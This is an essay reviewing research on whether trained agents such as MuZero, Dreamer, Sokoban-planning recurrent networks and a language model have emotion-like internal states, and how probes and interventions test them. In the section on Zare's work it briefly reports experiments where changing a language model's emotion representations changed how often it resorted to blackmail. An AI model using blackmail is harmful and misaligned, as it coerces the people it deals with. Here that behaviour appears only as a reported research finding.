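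A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In ForageWorld, predators appear near food, so a probe for danger might be detecting food instead. The researcher should test the probe when the agent is near food and no predator is around. She should also fit the same kind of probe to the untrained network, because even random recurrent weights can preserve a good deal of information about the past, as Wang, He and Jin's experiments with frozen memories showed.

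When a probe fails, the conclusion depends on how many others the researcher has tried. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, we have strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. The counting networks are a reason not to conclude that it is absent after only one or two failures.

To find out whether the forager uses the information, the researcher has to change it. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, did this with simulated foragers by holding certain hidden units at values that normally meant low food reserves. A researcher can test the danger signal the same way, by holding it high when no predator is present and low when one is charging. If the network uses the signal, it should run for cover in the first case and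 be slower to flee in the second. An equally large change to the hidden state in an arbitrary direction should have much less effect. If it doesn't, the behavior may have changed only because the intervention disrupted the network.

Such experiments can be inconclusive. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes attempts to change the answer of a language model that reasons in writing. The first method failed a check that the researchers had set beforehand, so they drew no conclusion from it. The second changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the model's eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. Similarly, a forager could swerve once when a researcher raises its danger signal and then continue to the patch, in which case the signal would affect its next step but not its plan.

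Showing that a state clearly affects behaviour meets only a weak standard. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses experiments in which changing a language model's representations of emotion concepts changed how often it resorted to blackmail. Zare accepts this as strong evidence that the model uses the representations, but not that they coordinate appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion would. Zare also applies Herrmann and Levinstein's test of *uniformity*, which requires the same way of reading a state to work across different subjects. For the forager, a probe for control fitted to encounters with predators should also show whether a hungry agent can reach food in time. EMA would pass easily because its rules are general, but a trained network might not.

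Zare says that emotions have no direct counterpart to accuracy because they can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false. That may be right about fear as a whole, but the judgements behind fear can be true or false. For example, a forager that expects to reach cover in three steps can be wrong.

### Can training give a state a function?

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz's definition of an emotional state requires a part whose *function* is to detect and respond to abnormal states. An engineer gave the hand-coded alarm that function, but nobody intended any particular part of the trained network to do this job, so one could object that the network only has states that happen to help.

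Many philosophers of biology would reject this objection. On the *selected-effects* theory, a part's function is whatever it did that caused selection to preserve it, so a part can have a function without a designer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in extending this to learning. Training preserves combinations of weights because of their effects on feedback, much as selection preserves traits in a population because of their effects on reproduction. In both cases, what something does explains why it is there.

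The theory needs limits, because some things persist because of their effects without having a function. In an example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Shea therefore lists the processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. They belong on the list because they build complex systems that reliably achieve outcomes in varied conditions, which a leak does not do. Butlin adds that learning is a product of evolution or design and has its own function.

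*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error. This difference hardly weakens the case that trained networks have functions, because each adjustment depends even more directly on what the weight does. A better reason for caution is that some features of a network remain from its random starting weights, and others may be harmless side effects.

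A researcher can therefore investigate whether training gave the forager's danger signal a function. She could train a second network from the same starting weights among predators that look and move the same but do no harm. If the second network develops the same signal with the same effect on movement, the danger probably wasn't the reason training preserved it. She should also suppress the signal in the original network and check whether predators catch the forager more often.

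Functions also help determine what the signal is about. Suppose it also switches on when a large cow appears in poor light. Does it represent predators, or "predators or large cows in poor light"? The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that correlation cannot solve it, since the signal correlates with both. But if training preserved the signal because fleeing from predators kept up the agent's reward, then its function is to detect predators, and its response to the cow is a false alarm.

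A drawback of this solution is that function depends on history. Suppose an engineer picks weights at random and they happen to match the trained forager's exactly. This network would escape predators just as well, but on this theory its danger signal would have no function until the network had begun to learn from feedback. Butlin accepts the corresponding conclusion about agency, that "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. But he still counts a system as an agent after engineers have stopped it from learning, because past learning still explains what it does.

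This is awkward if we only want to know how a robot will behave, since history makes no difference to that. But nobody is going to come across the lucky network, and the theory gives a sensible answer for networks that engineers have trained, because training can take the place of a designer's purpose.

An alarm needs only a part with a function, but an appraisal compares a situation with the agent's goals. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces goals because it takes account of how an action affects later situations and rewards. An image classifier learns the correct label for each picture separately, so it has no goal as a whole, even though its parts have functions. He says the same of a network trained to copy another agent's choices one at a time. By this account, a network trained this way to imitate the forager perfectly could not appraise anything, although it might have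 an alarm.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that when a language model's training only rewards predicting a missing word, it is hard to find a function in that training that is directed at things in the world. Such a function is easier to find in the forager's training, because the forager loses reward when a predator injures it.

### What a label proves

Renaming the written forager's alarm from "fear" to "x17" would not change how the agent behaves. Sloman warns that architectures with boxes labelled "emotion" may beg the question by assuming what a theory of emotion has to explain. The written forager should therefore have to pass the same tests as the trained one. The box is useful mainly because the researcher knows which part to disconnect.

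Names for learned states deserve the same suspicion. If a researcher labels certain steps "fear" and fits a probe to them, the word comes from her. Sloman similarly complains that networks trained to label images "happy" or "sad" have no idea what happiness and sadness are. Scheutz takes a better approach in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*. He asks what a state called "anger" contributes to foraging agents, which would be just as useful to ask if the state had no name.

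### Does the content have to be explicit?

Sloman writes that in simple mechanisms, goals and needs exist only *implicitly*, in the current states of interacting parts. More sophisticated systems also have *explicit* records, which can outlast their causes and combine with other information later. An agent can create, store or remove such a record without changing the rest of what it knows.

Suppose the engineer extends the written forager so that it stores the note "predator at the northern patch". If she deletes the note, the agent will go north again but still remember where the water is. In the trained network, caution about the north may be spread over hundreds of hidden values that also encode hunger and position, but it could still be explicit. To test this, the researcher could look for a change to the hidden state that removes the caution without affecting what the agent knows about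 the water. She could then try to create the same caution in a copy of the agent that no predator has chased, and see whether it lasts. If every change that removes the caution also makes the agent lose its way or stop sleeping, the caution is not explicit in the relevant sense.

What the network learned about predators in general is stored in its weights, which are fixed, so the agent cannot set that knowledge aside during an episode. Only what the agent has learned about this particular arena could be an explicit record in its hidden state.

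An alarm doesn't need explicit content. Sloman's reactive creatures can have alarms, and an insect can be startled without explicitly representing what startled it. A long-dormant desire for revenge does need explicit content, because it concerns a particular individual and act. So do the appraisals in EMA that distinguish several possible outcomes of one action. That content can still be spread across a network, as long as its parts can vary separately.

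A researcher who removes the caution shows that it is separable from the rest, but coping and meta-management require the agent to remove it itself. For example, the forager might stop avoiding the northern patch when food has run out everywhere else, even though it has learned nothing new about the predator. That could be coping, or hunger could be outweighing the caution. The researcher can test this by feeding the agent, because if the caution comes back, the agent never removed it.

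## Whether a trained agent has any process to interrupt

An alarm interrupts a process that is already running. A trained forager that computes each move from scratch may have no such process, so it could escape every predator without interrupting anything. Before looking for an alarm in a trained agent, a researcher needs to know whether the agent runs any slower process that an alarm could interrupt.

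### A machine that only changes state

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz point out that a *finite-state machine* could copy the behaviour of a simple emotional agent. Such a machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. A forager built this way might have the states "walk to food", "eat" and "hide". When a predator comes into view, the machine switches from "eat" to "hide" by the same kind of table lookup that switches it from "walk to food" to "eat" when it reaches a food patch. It changes state at once, so it needs no alarm to stop the eating.

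They argue that this does not scale to complex agents. Suppose an agent runs ten processes, each of which can be at any of ten stages. A designer who keeps the processes separate has to describe 100 stages and can then add one alarm that halts whatever is running. A single finite-state machine needs ten billion states, one for every combination of stages, and its table has to specify what the agent does in each state when a predator appears.

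This objection, like Sloman's guess about the size of a purely reactive brain, is weaker against a trained network, which doesn't store its responses case by case. Even if each of the forager's 512 hidden units could only be on or off, they would have 2^512 combinations, all handled by one set of weights. Time is a more serious limit, because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only so many calculations in sequence before it has to act. If a problem needs more than that, the agent must spread the work over several steps, and a predator can arrive before it finishes.

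### Networks that act at once

The simplest deep agents pass each observation through the network once and carry nothing over to the next step. The network has all the information for that step when the pass begins, so nothing new can arrive partway through. These agents are the closest to the finite-state machine. They can swerve away from danger, but swerving doesn't end any calculation that would otherwise have continued.

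Dreamer learns a world model and improves by imagining the future, but it does this imagining only during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that consists of a world model, an actor and a critic. During training, the world model and the actor generate imagined sequences with a horizon of 16 steps, and the actor learns from these. When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning".

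Dreamer, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data, learns from imagined experience. Once trained, it doesn't imagine anything while it acts, so if a monster appears as it explores a cave, there is no imagining to interrupt. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes every version up to DreamerV4 as learning from imagination in this way. PlaNet, the system Dreamer was developed from, did plan each action while acting.

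Dreamer still has a recurrent state, which could hold a destination from one step to the next. Its world model learns partly by comparing the state it predicted with the state it then encoded, much as Marinier, Laird and Lewis's agent compares an event with its prediction. The actor receives enough information to work out the difference between the two states, so training might teach it to respond to surprises. It would respond by choosing a different action, though, because it has no deliberation to interrupt.

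### A search that always finishes

MuZero does think before it acts. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combined a learned model with a tree search. Before each move, the agent does the following:

1. It encodes its recent observations as a hidden state.
2. From there, it follows a path of imagined actions. At each point it favours actions that have a high estimated value, that its learned policy recommends, or that it has tried less often.
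3. When the path reaches a new point, the model predicts the reward, the value and the most promising next actions.
4. It passes the value back along the path, so that the estimates for all the earlier actions improve.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then picks an action according to how often the search visited it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each path through a search tree is a different sequence of decisions. MuZero searches such a tree, so it compares several possible futures, which Dreamer's actor doesn't do.

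MuZero's search is slow enough to be worth interrupting, but the design includes no way to interrupt it. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per search in Atari games, regardless of the situation. The game also pauses during each search. When the search ends, the agent acts, receives a new observation and searches again from there. It behaves like a finite-state machine with an elaborate way of choosing its next state. If a ghost has appeared in the meantime, the new search takes it into account, and the agent has no earlier plan to abandon.

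This works only while the search is fast compared with events. In the Atari tests, the agent searched on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action in between, so it could not respond to a threat that appeared just after a search until the next one. This delay does little harm in a video game, but a robot in traffic might need to stop sooner.

Training can also make the search less important. On Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more simulations helped only slightly, and that the gains levelled off at around 100. A trained MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following its learned policy. In Go, however, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that searching with the learned model improved on the policy alone in two simple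 control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in the Atari game Breakout. Like Simon's skilled cyclist, an agent with enough practice may have little deliberation left to interrupt.

### Pacing before a push

The best evidence that training alone can produce a slow process comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

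Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent agent on this game without giving it a world model or a search procedure. Their network, DRC, runs its three layers in sequence three times before each move and carries its hidden state over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of ordinary levels it had never seen, compared with 96% for a large network without memory.

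They then gave trained agents up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which the agents' actions had no effect. The agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from further calculation on the same information. A simpler recurrent network did not improve, so memory alone does not guarantee a useful slow process.

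Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle and returned to the same square without touching a box. Every step cost 0.1 points, so this looked like a waste. They proposed that the pacing gave the network time to finish its plan, and tested the idea in several ways:

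- They used a probe to read where the network expected each box to go. When pacing began, the plan was worse than at comparable moments without pacing, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 51% against 68%.
- The plan also improved about 60% faster during pacing, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60.
- When they forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early pacing disappeared.
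- When they replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more often these agents stood still instead of walking in circles.

Together, these results convincingly show that the agent has a process that takes longer than one step, and that its behaviour depends on how far that process has got. The last two are especially convincing because the experiments changed the agent's opportunities to wait instead of only observing it.

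That dependence resembles Sloman's meta-management, but it may have a simpler explanation. While a plan is incomplete, the network may not represent any push strongly enough to select it, so it would make harmless moves by default. It would then pace without any part of it checking whether the plan was ready.

Pacing also does the opposite of what an alarm does, because the Sokoban agent delays its actions until its slower calculations have caught up. This suits a puzzle in which nothing moves unless the player moves and the worst mistakes are permanent.

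The agent also paces when a level has become unsolvable, until time runs out. Every step carries the same penalty, so once no further push can bring any reward, walking in circles is as good as any other way of spending the time, even though it looks like the point at which Marinier, Laird and Lewis's agent gave up on its impossible maze.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan in its hidden state. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would step onto it, whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions looked like arrows linking boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the predictions steadily came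 closer to what the agent eventually did.

To test whether the network used these plans, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the hidden state so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

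| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random change | Route of a box | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, probably because almost any disruption of the short route can push the agent onto the only alternative. Their success varied widely from one direction to another. The gap is still large, especially in the third layer.

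These levels were handmade and fairly easy. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, trying to redirect boxes at about 24,000 points in difficult standard levels. They succeeded 49% of the time on average. Some pushes would have made the puzzle unsolvable, and the agent tended to resist those, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. By that measure, they succeeded 82.5% of the time. When they stopped interfering, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Changing the agent's predicted route for itself worked only 7% of the time on average, so the plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes should go.

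This plan, which nobody designed, meets a requirement that many trained agents would fail. It is a goal-directed process that starts before any disturbance, continues over many steps and controls what the agent does. In 2024 the box probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing network that has no memory. Such a network would have to rebuild its plan at every step, so it could plan well without having a continuing process for an alarm to interrupt.

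### Deliberation or competing activations?

Secondary emotions such as apprehension require deliberation, so the Sokoban agent can have them only if it compares multi-step plans with meaningful parts. If its activations just compete until one wins, the agent is only what Sloman calls "proto-deliberative" and does not meet that requirement.

The Sokoban agent contains that kind of competition. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds its plans. Groups of hidden units called path channels each represent movement in one direction, with one unit for every square. If the unit for "right" is active at a square, a box on that square will go right.

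The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets, then extends them towards each other one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. If a path runs into a wall, the negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few moves, which lets another path develop. When two paths from the same box are possible, their units suppress each other until only the stronger path stays active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active.

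To check that the path channels held the plan, the researchers erased the channels' memory of the previous step. Erasing it in all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the groups differed in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

Judged against Sloman's conditions, the plans clearly have several steps. They also combine parts systematically, because "right at this square" means the same thing in every plan and the same connections extend paths all over the board. When the researchers strengthened those connections by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level, which a system that stored its responses case by case could not have done.

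The comparison of alternatives is the weakest part. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network gave each plan a value and chose the best, found none, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search in this sense. The 2025 analysis found something closer to a value in the activity that spreads from targets and obstacles and determines which path survives. But this activity doesn't measure a path's length, even though every step reduces the score. The network usually picks the shorter path because it joins up first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

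Whether a system with a winner-takes-all contest is merely proto-deliberative depends on what the competing options represent. MuZero also makes its final choice by comparing numbers, but these count how often its search visited each action, and they summarise hundreds of imagined futures. In the Sokoban network, the competitors are parts of multi-step paths that the network has built, tested against obstacles and sometimes abandoned, which involves much more than choosing between two simple reflexes.

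The Sokoban agent therefore deliberates only about where things should move on a grid. These experiments give no evidence that it could consider what it would do if a wall were about to disappear, or worry about a box it had not yet pushed. MuZero meets Sloman's condition about alternatives more fully, but its designers wrote the search by hand, and training supplied only the predictions and recommendations it uses.

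### Revising a plan and interrupting it

Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent on levels where walls appeared and disappeared, which never happened in training, and the agent adapted its plan. If their network works like the ones that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, a new wall would add negative activity to the path, and the ordinary planning connections would carry that activity backwards. In this account, no separate part detects abnormal states, so the planner would be correcting its own work, like the copying program that checks the eject button after each photograph.

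The network has, however, learned to set part of a plan aside and resume it later, which would be useful in an interruptible agent. Two boxes sometimes have to pass through the same square at different times and in different directions. In these cases, long-term units store the second movement well in advance, while short-term units handle the first. Only the short-term units compete, so the second movement stays stored without interfering with the first. Once the first box has moved, the long-term units pass the second movement to the short-term units. Simon's interrupted programs can also set plans aside and resume them, but the network does so on its own schedule rather than in response to an emergency.

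A game with enemies would make a better test. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC agents on MiniPacman, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze of food, and Bush's group found evidence of planning there too. A researcher could read the planned route to the food from the agent's hidden state, introduce a ghost, and check whether the route remains there while the agent flees. If it does, the agent has suspended its plan. If the escape route overwrites it, the agent has switched plans, as a finite-state machine would.

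### Learning when to stop

Other researchers have given agents an explicit way to stop thinking or abandon a course of action, and let training determine when they use it.

In *adaptive computation time*, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, a network can run a variable number of internal steps on one input. After each step, an extra output produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the total reaches about 1. If the outputs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after the third step. Training adds a small penalty for each step, so the network learns to take more steps only when they help. Because the input stays the same throughout these steps, a more urgent event cannot interrupt them.

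*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017), by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues, went further by adding a *metacontroller*, a separate learning component that chooses which computations the agent performs and how many. It manages several "experts", some of which use a model of the world. Broekens and Verbeek's agent used pleasure to set how much it imagined, and the metacontroller learns to make that kind of choice without a signal named after an emotion. It is also the closest example here to Sloman's meta-management, because it exists only to control the agent's own processing, although its designers built it in for that purpose.

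Breaking off an action calls for something different. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a course of action with its own policy and its own rule for ending, such as "walk to the northern patch". An agent with interruptible options compares values as it goes and stops when:

value of continuing the current option < value of the best alternative

Suppose walking north is worth 6 to the forager and hiding is worth 5. When a predator appears on the route, the value of walking north falls to 2, so the forager drops that option and hides. In a version with learned termination, the network outputs a probability of stopping in each situation, and training raises that probability wherever switching is better than continuing.

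This is a real interruption, because the walk began before the predator appeared and would otherwise have continued. It is less clearly an alarm, because the same comparison would make the forager turn aside for a slightly better berry patch. The comparison serves to detect better opportunities of every kind, not emergencies in particular. It also relies on the agent's estimate of value, which may be wrong or slow to calculate, whereas Sloman's alarms react quickly to crude patterns.

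Learned termination can also leave an agent with nothing to interrupt, as with the finite-state machine. If switching carries no penalty and the value estimates are accurate, an agent that chooses afresh at every step never does worse than one that persists, so training provides little incentive to keep any option going. A designer can add a small penalty for each switch, but the agent's persistence then comes partly from the designer.

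Recent work makes the problem more pressing. *OptionZero* (2025) adds learned options to a search like MuZero's, and an agent that commits to longer courses of action has more need of a way to interrupt them. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) deals with environments that don't wait for the agent to finish planning, and has the agent learn how much to plan. While the agent searches, it carries out actions it has already committed to. If the next four actions are fixed, the search starts from the situation they will lead to.

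This is much closer to the problem that Simon described, since a stone can now arrive while the agent is thinking. But the method needs a perfect simulator to predict where the committed actions will lead. In a less predictable environment, the agent might discover after the second action that the remaining two would take it under a car. A planning budget set in advance could not help then, and something would have to cancel those actions.

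| Design | What training determines | What the designer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time | How long to work on each input | The stopping output and the cost of each step |
| Metacontroller | Which computations to run, and how many | The metacontroller and its experts |
| Options with learned termination | Where each course of action should end | The options framework and the stopping output |
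| *Finding the Time to Think* | How much planning to do | The tree search and the rule for committed actions |
| Sokoban agent that paces | When to delay a push | A fixed number of internal rounds per move, with no stopping mechanism |

The first four designs are partly dedicated mechanisms, because their designers built in a way for the agent to stop. They show that training can find good moments to use such a mechanism. Only the Sokoban agent learned to control its thinking time without one. It learned to wait by using the moves it already had, in a game where hesitating did little harm and a hasty push could make the puzzle unsolvable.

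## Whether learned internal states persist and act on the whole agent

The Sokoban agent maintains a plan over many moves, so an alarm would have something to interrupt. An emotional state can also matter without interrupting anything if it lasts and changes much of what an agent does. Biologists have had to work out how to recognise such a state in animals that cannot report their feelings and whose brains are very different from ours.

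### Criteria that a fly could meet

Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, define an emotion as a central state of the nervous system that particular stimuli trigger. The state then causes behaviour, bodily changes and changes in thinking. Most psychologists count those effects as part of the emotion, while Anderson and Adolphs treat them as its consequences. They don't ask whether flies feel fear. They ask whether flies have internal states with four features:

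| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The state comes in degrees, and a higher degree can bring a different behaviour | Prey freeze while a predator is far away and flee when it gets close |
| Valence | States come in opposites that produce opposite behaviour | An animal approaches one smell and withdraws from another |
| Persistence | The state outlasts whatever triggered it | Flies stay more active after repeated puffs of air |
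| Generalisation | Many things can trigger the state, and it affects responses to other things | Honeybees that have been shaken hard respond more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell |

The last two best distinguish an emotion from a reflex, and researchers can look for them in behaviour alone. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, most of the stressful treatments came before the flies entered the test arena, so any effect on their movement had to outlast the treatment. Longer isolation or shaking also changed their movement more.

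Unlike Sloman's definition, these criteria don't require a separate process for the emotion to disturb, so an agent with a single policy could meet them. They also don't require information about who caused an event or whether the agent can control it. The drawback is that they are broad. Anderson and Adolphs mention that some researchers call hunger a "homeostatic emotion", and a trained forager that ran low on energy might come close to meeting the criteria. Anderson and Adolphs offer the four features as a starting point, after which researchers should find the internal state and test whether it causes the behaviour.

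### A trough in the mouse brain

Anderson and other researchers have since found a state in mice that shows what persistence could look like inside a network. Stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops the attack, yet few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, therefore examined the neurons' joint activity. They fitted a mathematical model of how this activity changed from moment to moment to recordings from six mice that had met intruders in their cages. The model had no labels for what the mice were doing.

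One pattern of activity, involving about 20% of the neurons, changed much more slowly than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while the mouse mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 while the mouse attacked. An attack lasted about five seconds, but the pattern stayed high between attacks. After the intruder was removed, the pattern took tens of seconds to fade.

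This is an approximate *line attractor*. Imagine a marble in a long, level gutter. If you push it up the side, it rolls back down, but if you push it along the gutter, it stays where you leave it. Its position therefore keeps a record of how far you have pushed it. A marble in a round bowl would keep no such record, because it always returns to the same point. In the mouse, position along the gutter corresponds to how aggressive the animal is, and the gutter is only approximately level, so the activity slowly drifts back:

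activity left after t seconds = starting activity × e^(−t/τ)

The slow pattern had a time constant τ of more than 50 seconds. After 10 seconds, 82% of the activity remains if τ is 50 seconds, but less than 0.01% remains if τ is 1 second.

A single structure like this can provide both persistence and scalability, because each new provocation moves the activity further along and little of it is lost in between. There is also some sign of generalisation, since a mouse that meets a second intruder soon after the first is more likely to attack and attacks sooner, according to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*.

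In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) disturbed the activity directly, because recordings can't show that the slow pattern causes anything. According to Zare's summary, the effects of stimulation along the attractor added up and lasted, while activity pushed off the attractor returned to it. Researchers could run this demanding test much more easily on an artificial network than on a mouse.

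Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in a nearby region that is active during mating. In that region, neurons with fast dynamics responded to specific actions. So the mouse brain doesn't represent all social behaviour in the same way.

### Agents that lose a scent

Trained agents can also switch between distinct modes of behaviour. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to find the source of a smell, as flying insects do. Each agent had 64 hidden units and sensed only the wind and the strength of the smell at its location. The smell came in scattered puffs and the wind sometimes changed direction, so the agent often lost the trail.

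What it did next depended roughly on how long ago it had last smelled anything:

- For less than half a second, it kept *tracking*, either flying straight towards the source or skimming the edge of the plume.
- At about half a second, it began *recovering*, with large movements that usually went across the wind.
- After more than a second, it was typically *lost*, and flew in spirals or wove from side to side.

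The agent learned these modes without anyone programming them. Its hidden state contained the time since the last puff and a running average of recent smells, neither of which the agent could sense directly. The hidden state's activity traced a funnel while the agent was tracking and a loop while it was lost. Four of the five agents examined showed this arrangement.

The agents change tactics as the delay grows, much as prey freezes and then flees, so they have something like scalability. They show much less persistence. A "lost" agent returns to tracking as soon as it finds the plume again, whereas a frightened rabbit stays tense for a while after the fox disappears. Most of the network's memory covered only about half a second, which seems to be all the task needed. An agent that tracked more cautiously when it found the plume after being lost for a long time would be better evidence of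 persistence.

The agent can only move and turn, so the state also has little to generalise to. The evidence comes from recorded activity, so it does not show whether the network uses its timer to switch modes.

### Learning after the weights are frozen

A lasting state is more useful when an agent has to remember how well things have gone. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on a long series of gambling problems, each with two options that had unknown probabilities of reward. At every step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs.

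The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the purpose. Since the weights could no longer change, this learning had to take place in the hidden state, which means ordinary reward training had produced a second, faster learning process there.

The network also learned faster when the odds of winning kept changing than when they were stable, as people do. For example, after a single win, a learning rate of 0.1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.55, while a rate of 0.4 raises it to 0.7. In the experiment, which included both stable and changing periods, about 37% of the hidden units tracked how changeable the odds were.

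This is the closest these experiments come to a learned modulator. It changes how strongly each outcome affects later choices without specifying an action, and the network sets it during the task. Fumarola and Ruan's "dopamine" number was instead a hand-set multiplier that acted only during training. A recurrent agent with frozen weights can also keep responding to unexpected rewards. This matters for Broekens's theory because joy and distress in that theory are errors in predicted reward, which would seem to end when training does.

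Still, changeable odds are neither good nor bad, so this state lacks valence and resembles alertness more than fear. The task is also too narrow to show effects on anything except gambling.

Animals may divide learning in the same way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites an experiment in which learning across sessions depended on changes to connections in part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on recurrent activity there.

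### Pushing a learned state off course

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* and changed the hidden states themselves. They trained agents on mazes and simple video games. An agent faced the same maze many times in a row. After each attempt, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could remember the maze without any change to its weights.

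After a few attempts, the agent's hidden state began to follow the same closed loop on every trip through the maze. When the researchers disturbed either the hidden state or the agent's situation in the maze, the hidden state left the loop briefly and then returned. To measure this, they ran two nearly identical copies of an agent and tracked the gap between them, which shrank in trained agents and grew in networks with random weights. The pattern held for several kinds of recurrent network and two very different training methods.

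Different loops also corresponded to different behaviours, and the more similar two behaviours were, the more similar their loops tended to be in shape. Li and colleagues suggest that this might partly explain why recurrent agents often adapt well to new tasks.

The agents' memories therefore persist and are closely tied to what they do. But an emotion has to outlast the event that triggers it, and a loop that cancels every disturbance does nearly the opposite. In the mouse, an encounter with an intruder shifts neural activity, and the shift lasts for a while. In the maze agent, the effect of a disturbance soon disappears and only the routine remains. If a fright faded in the same way, it would leave no trace. The maze contained nothing frightening, however, so an agent trained among predators might develop something different.

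No study appears to have tested recurrent, world-model or memory-augmented agents against Anderson and Adolphs's criteria, or any comparable definition of emotion. The interventions on Sokoban agents targeted their plans, and those on simulated foragers targeted their food reserves. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reasons such work is rare. Researchers often judge agents by their scores, and many tools for analysing internal states came from work on language. A recurrent agent's state also depends on everything that has happened to it, so researchers have to construct whole histories it might really encounter instead of testing it on unrelated snapshots.

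*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes an agent with a hand-added part that sets the balance between saving energy and achieving goals. Training the agent to survive determined how that part behaved. Over 1,000 trials, it gave strong priority to energy in more than half of the situations that arose and strong priority to achievement in about 18%. Because the part was added by hand, the study can't show that training would have produced it.

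### Finding 171 emotions in a language model

The best-studied emotion-like states in a trained network come from a language model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, had released. They located its representations of emotions as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "spiteful".
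2. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or any direct synonym.
3. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion.
4. From each average, they subtracted the average over all the emotions, and they removed patterns that also varied in unemotional conversations.

The result for each emotion is a *vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity whose strength can be measured in any other text. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great because Tylenol had taken away their pain, and asked for help getting more. When the dose was changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became stronger, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The model was responding to what the dose implied, much as an appraisal would.

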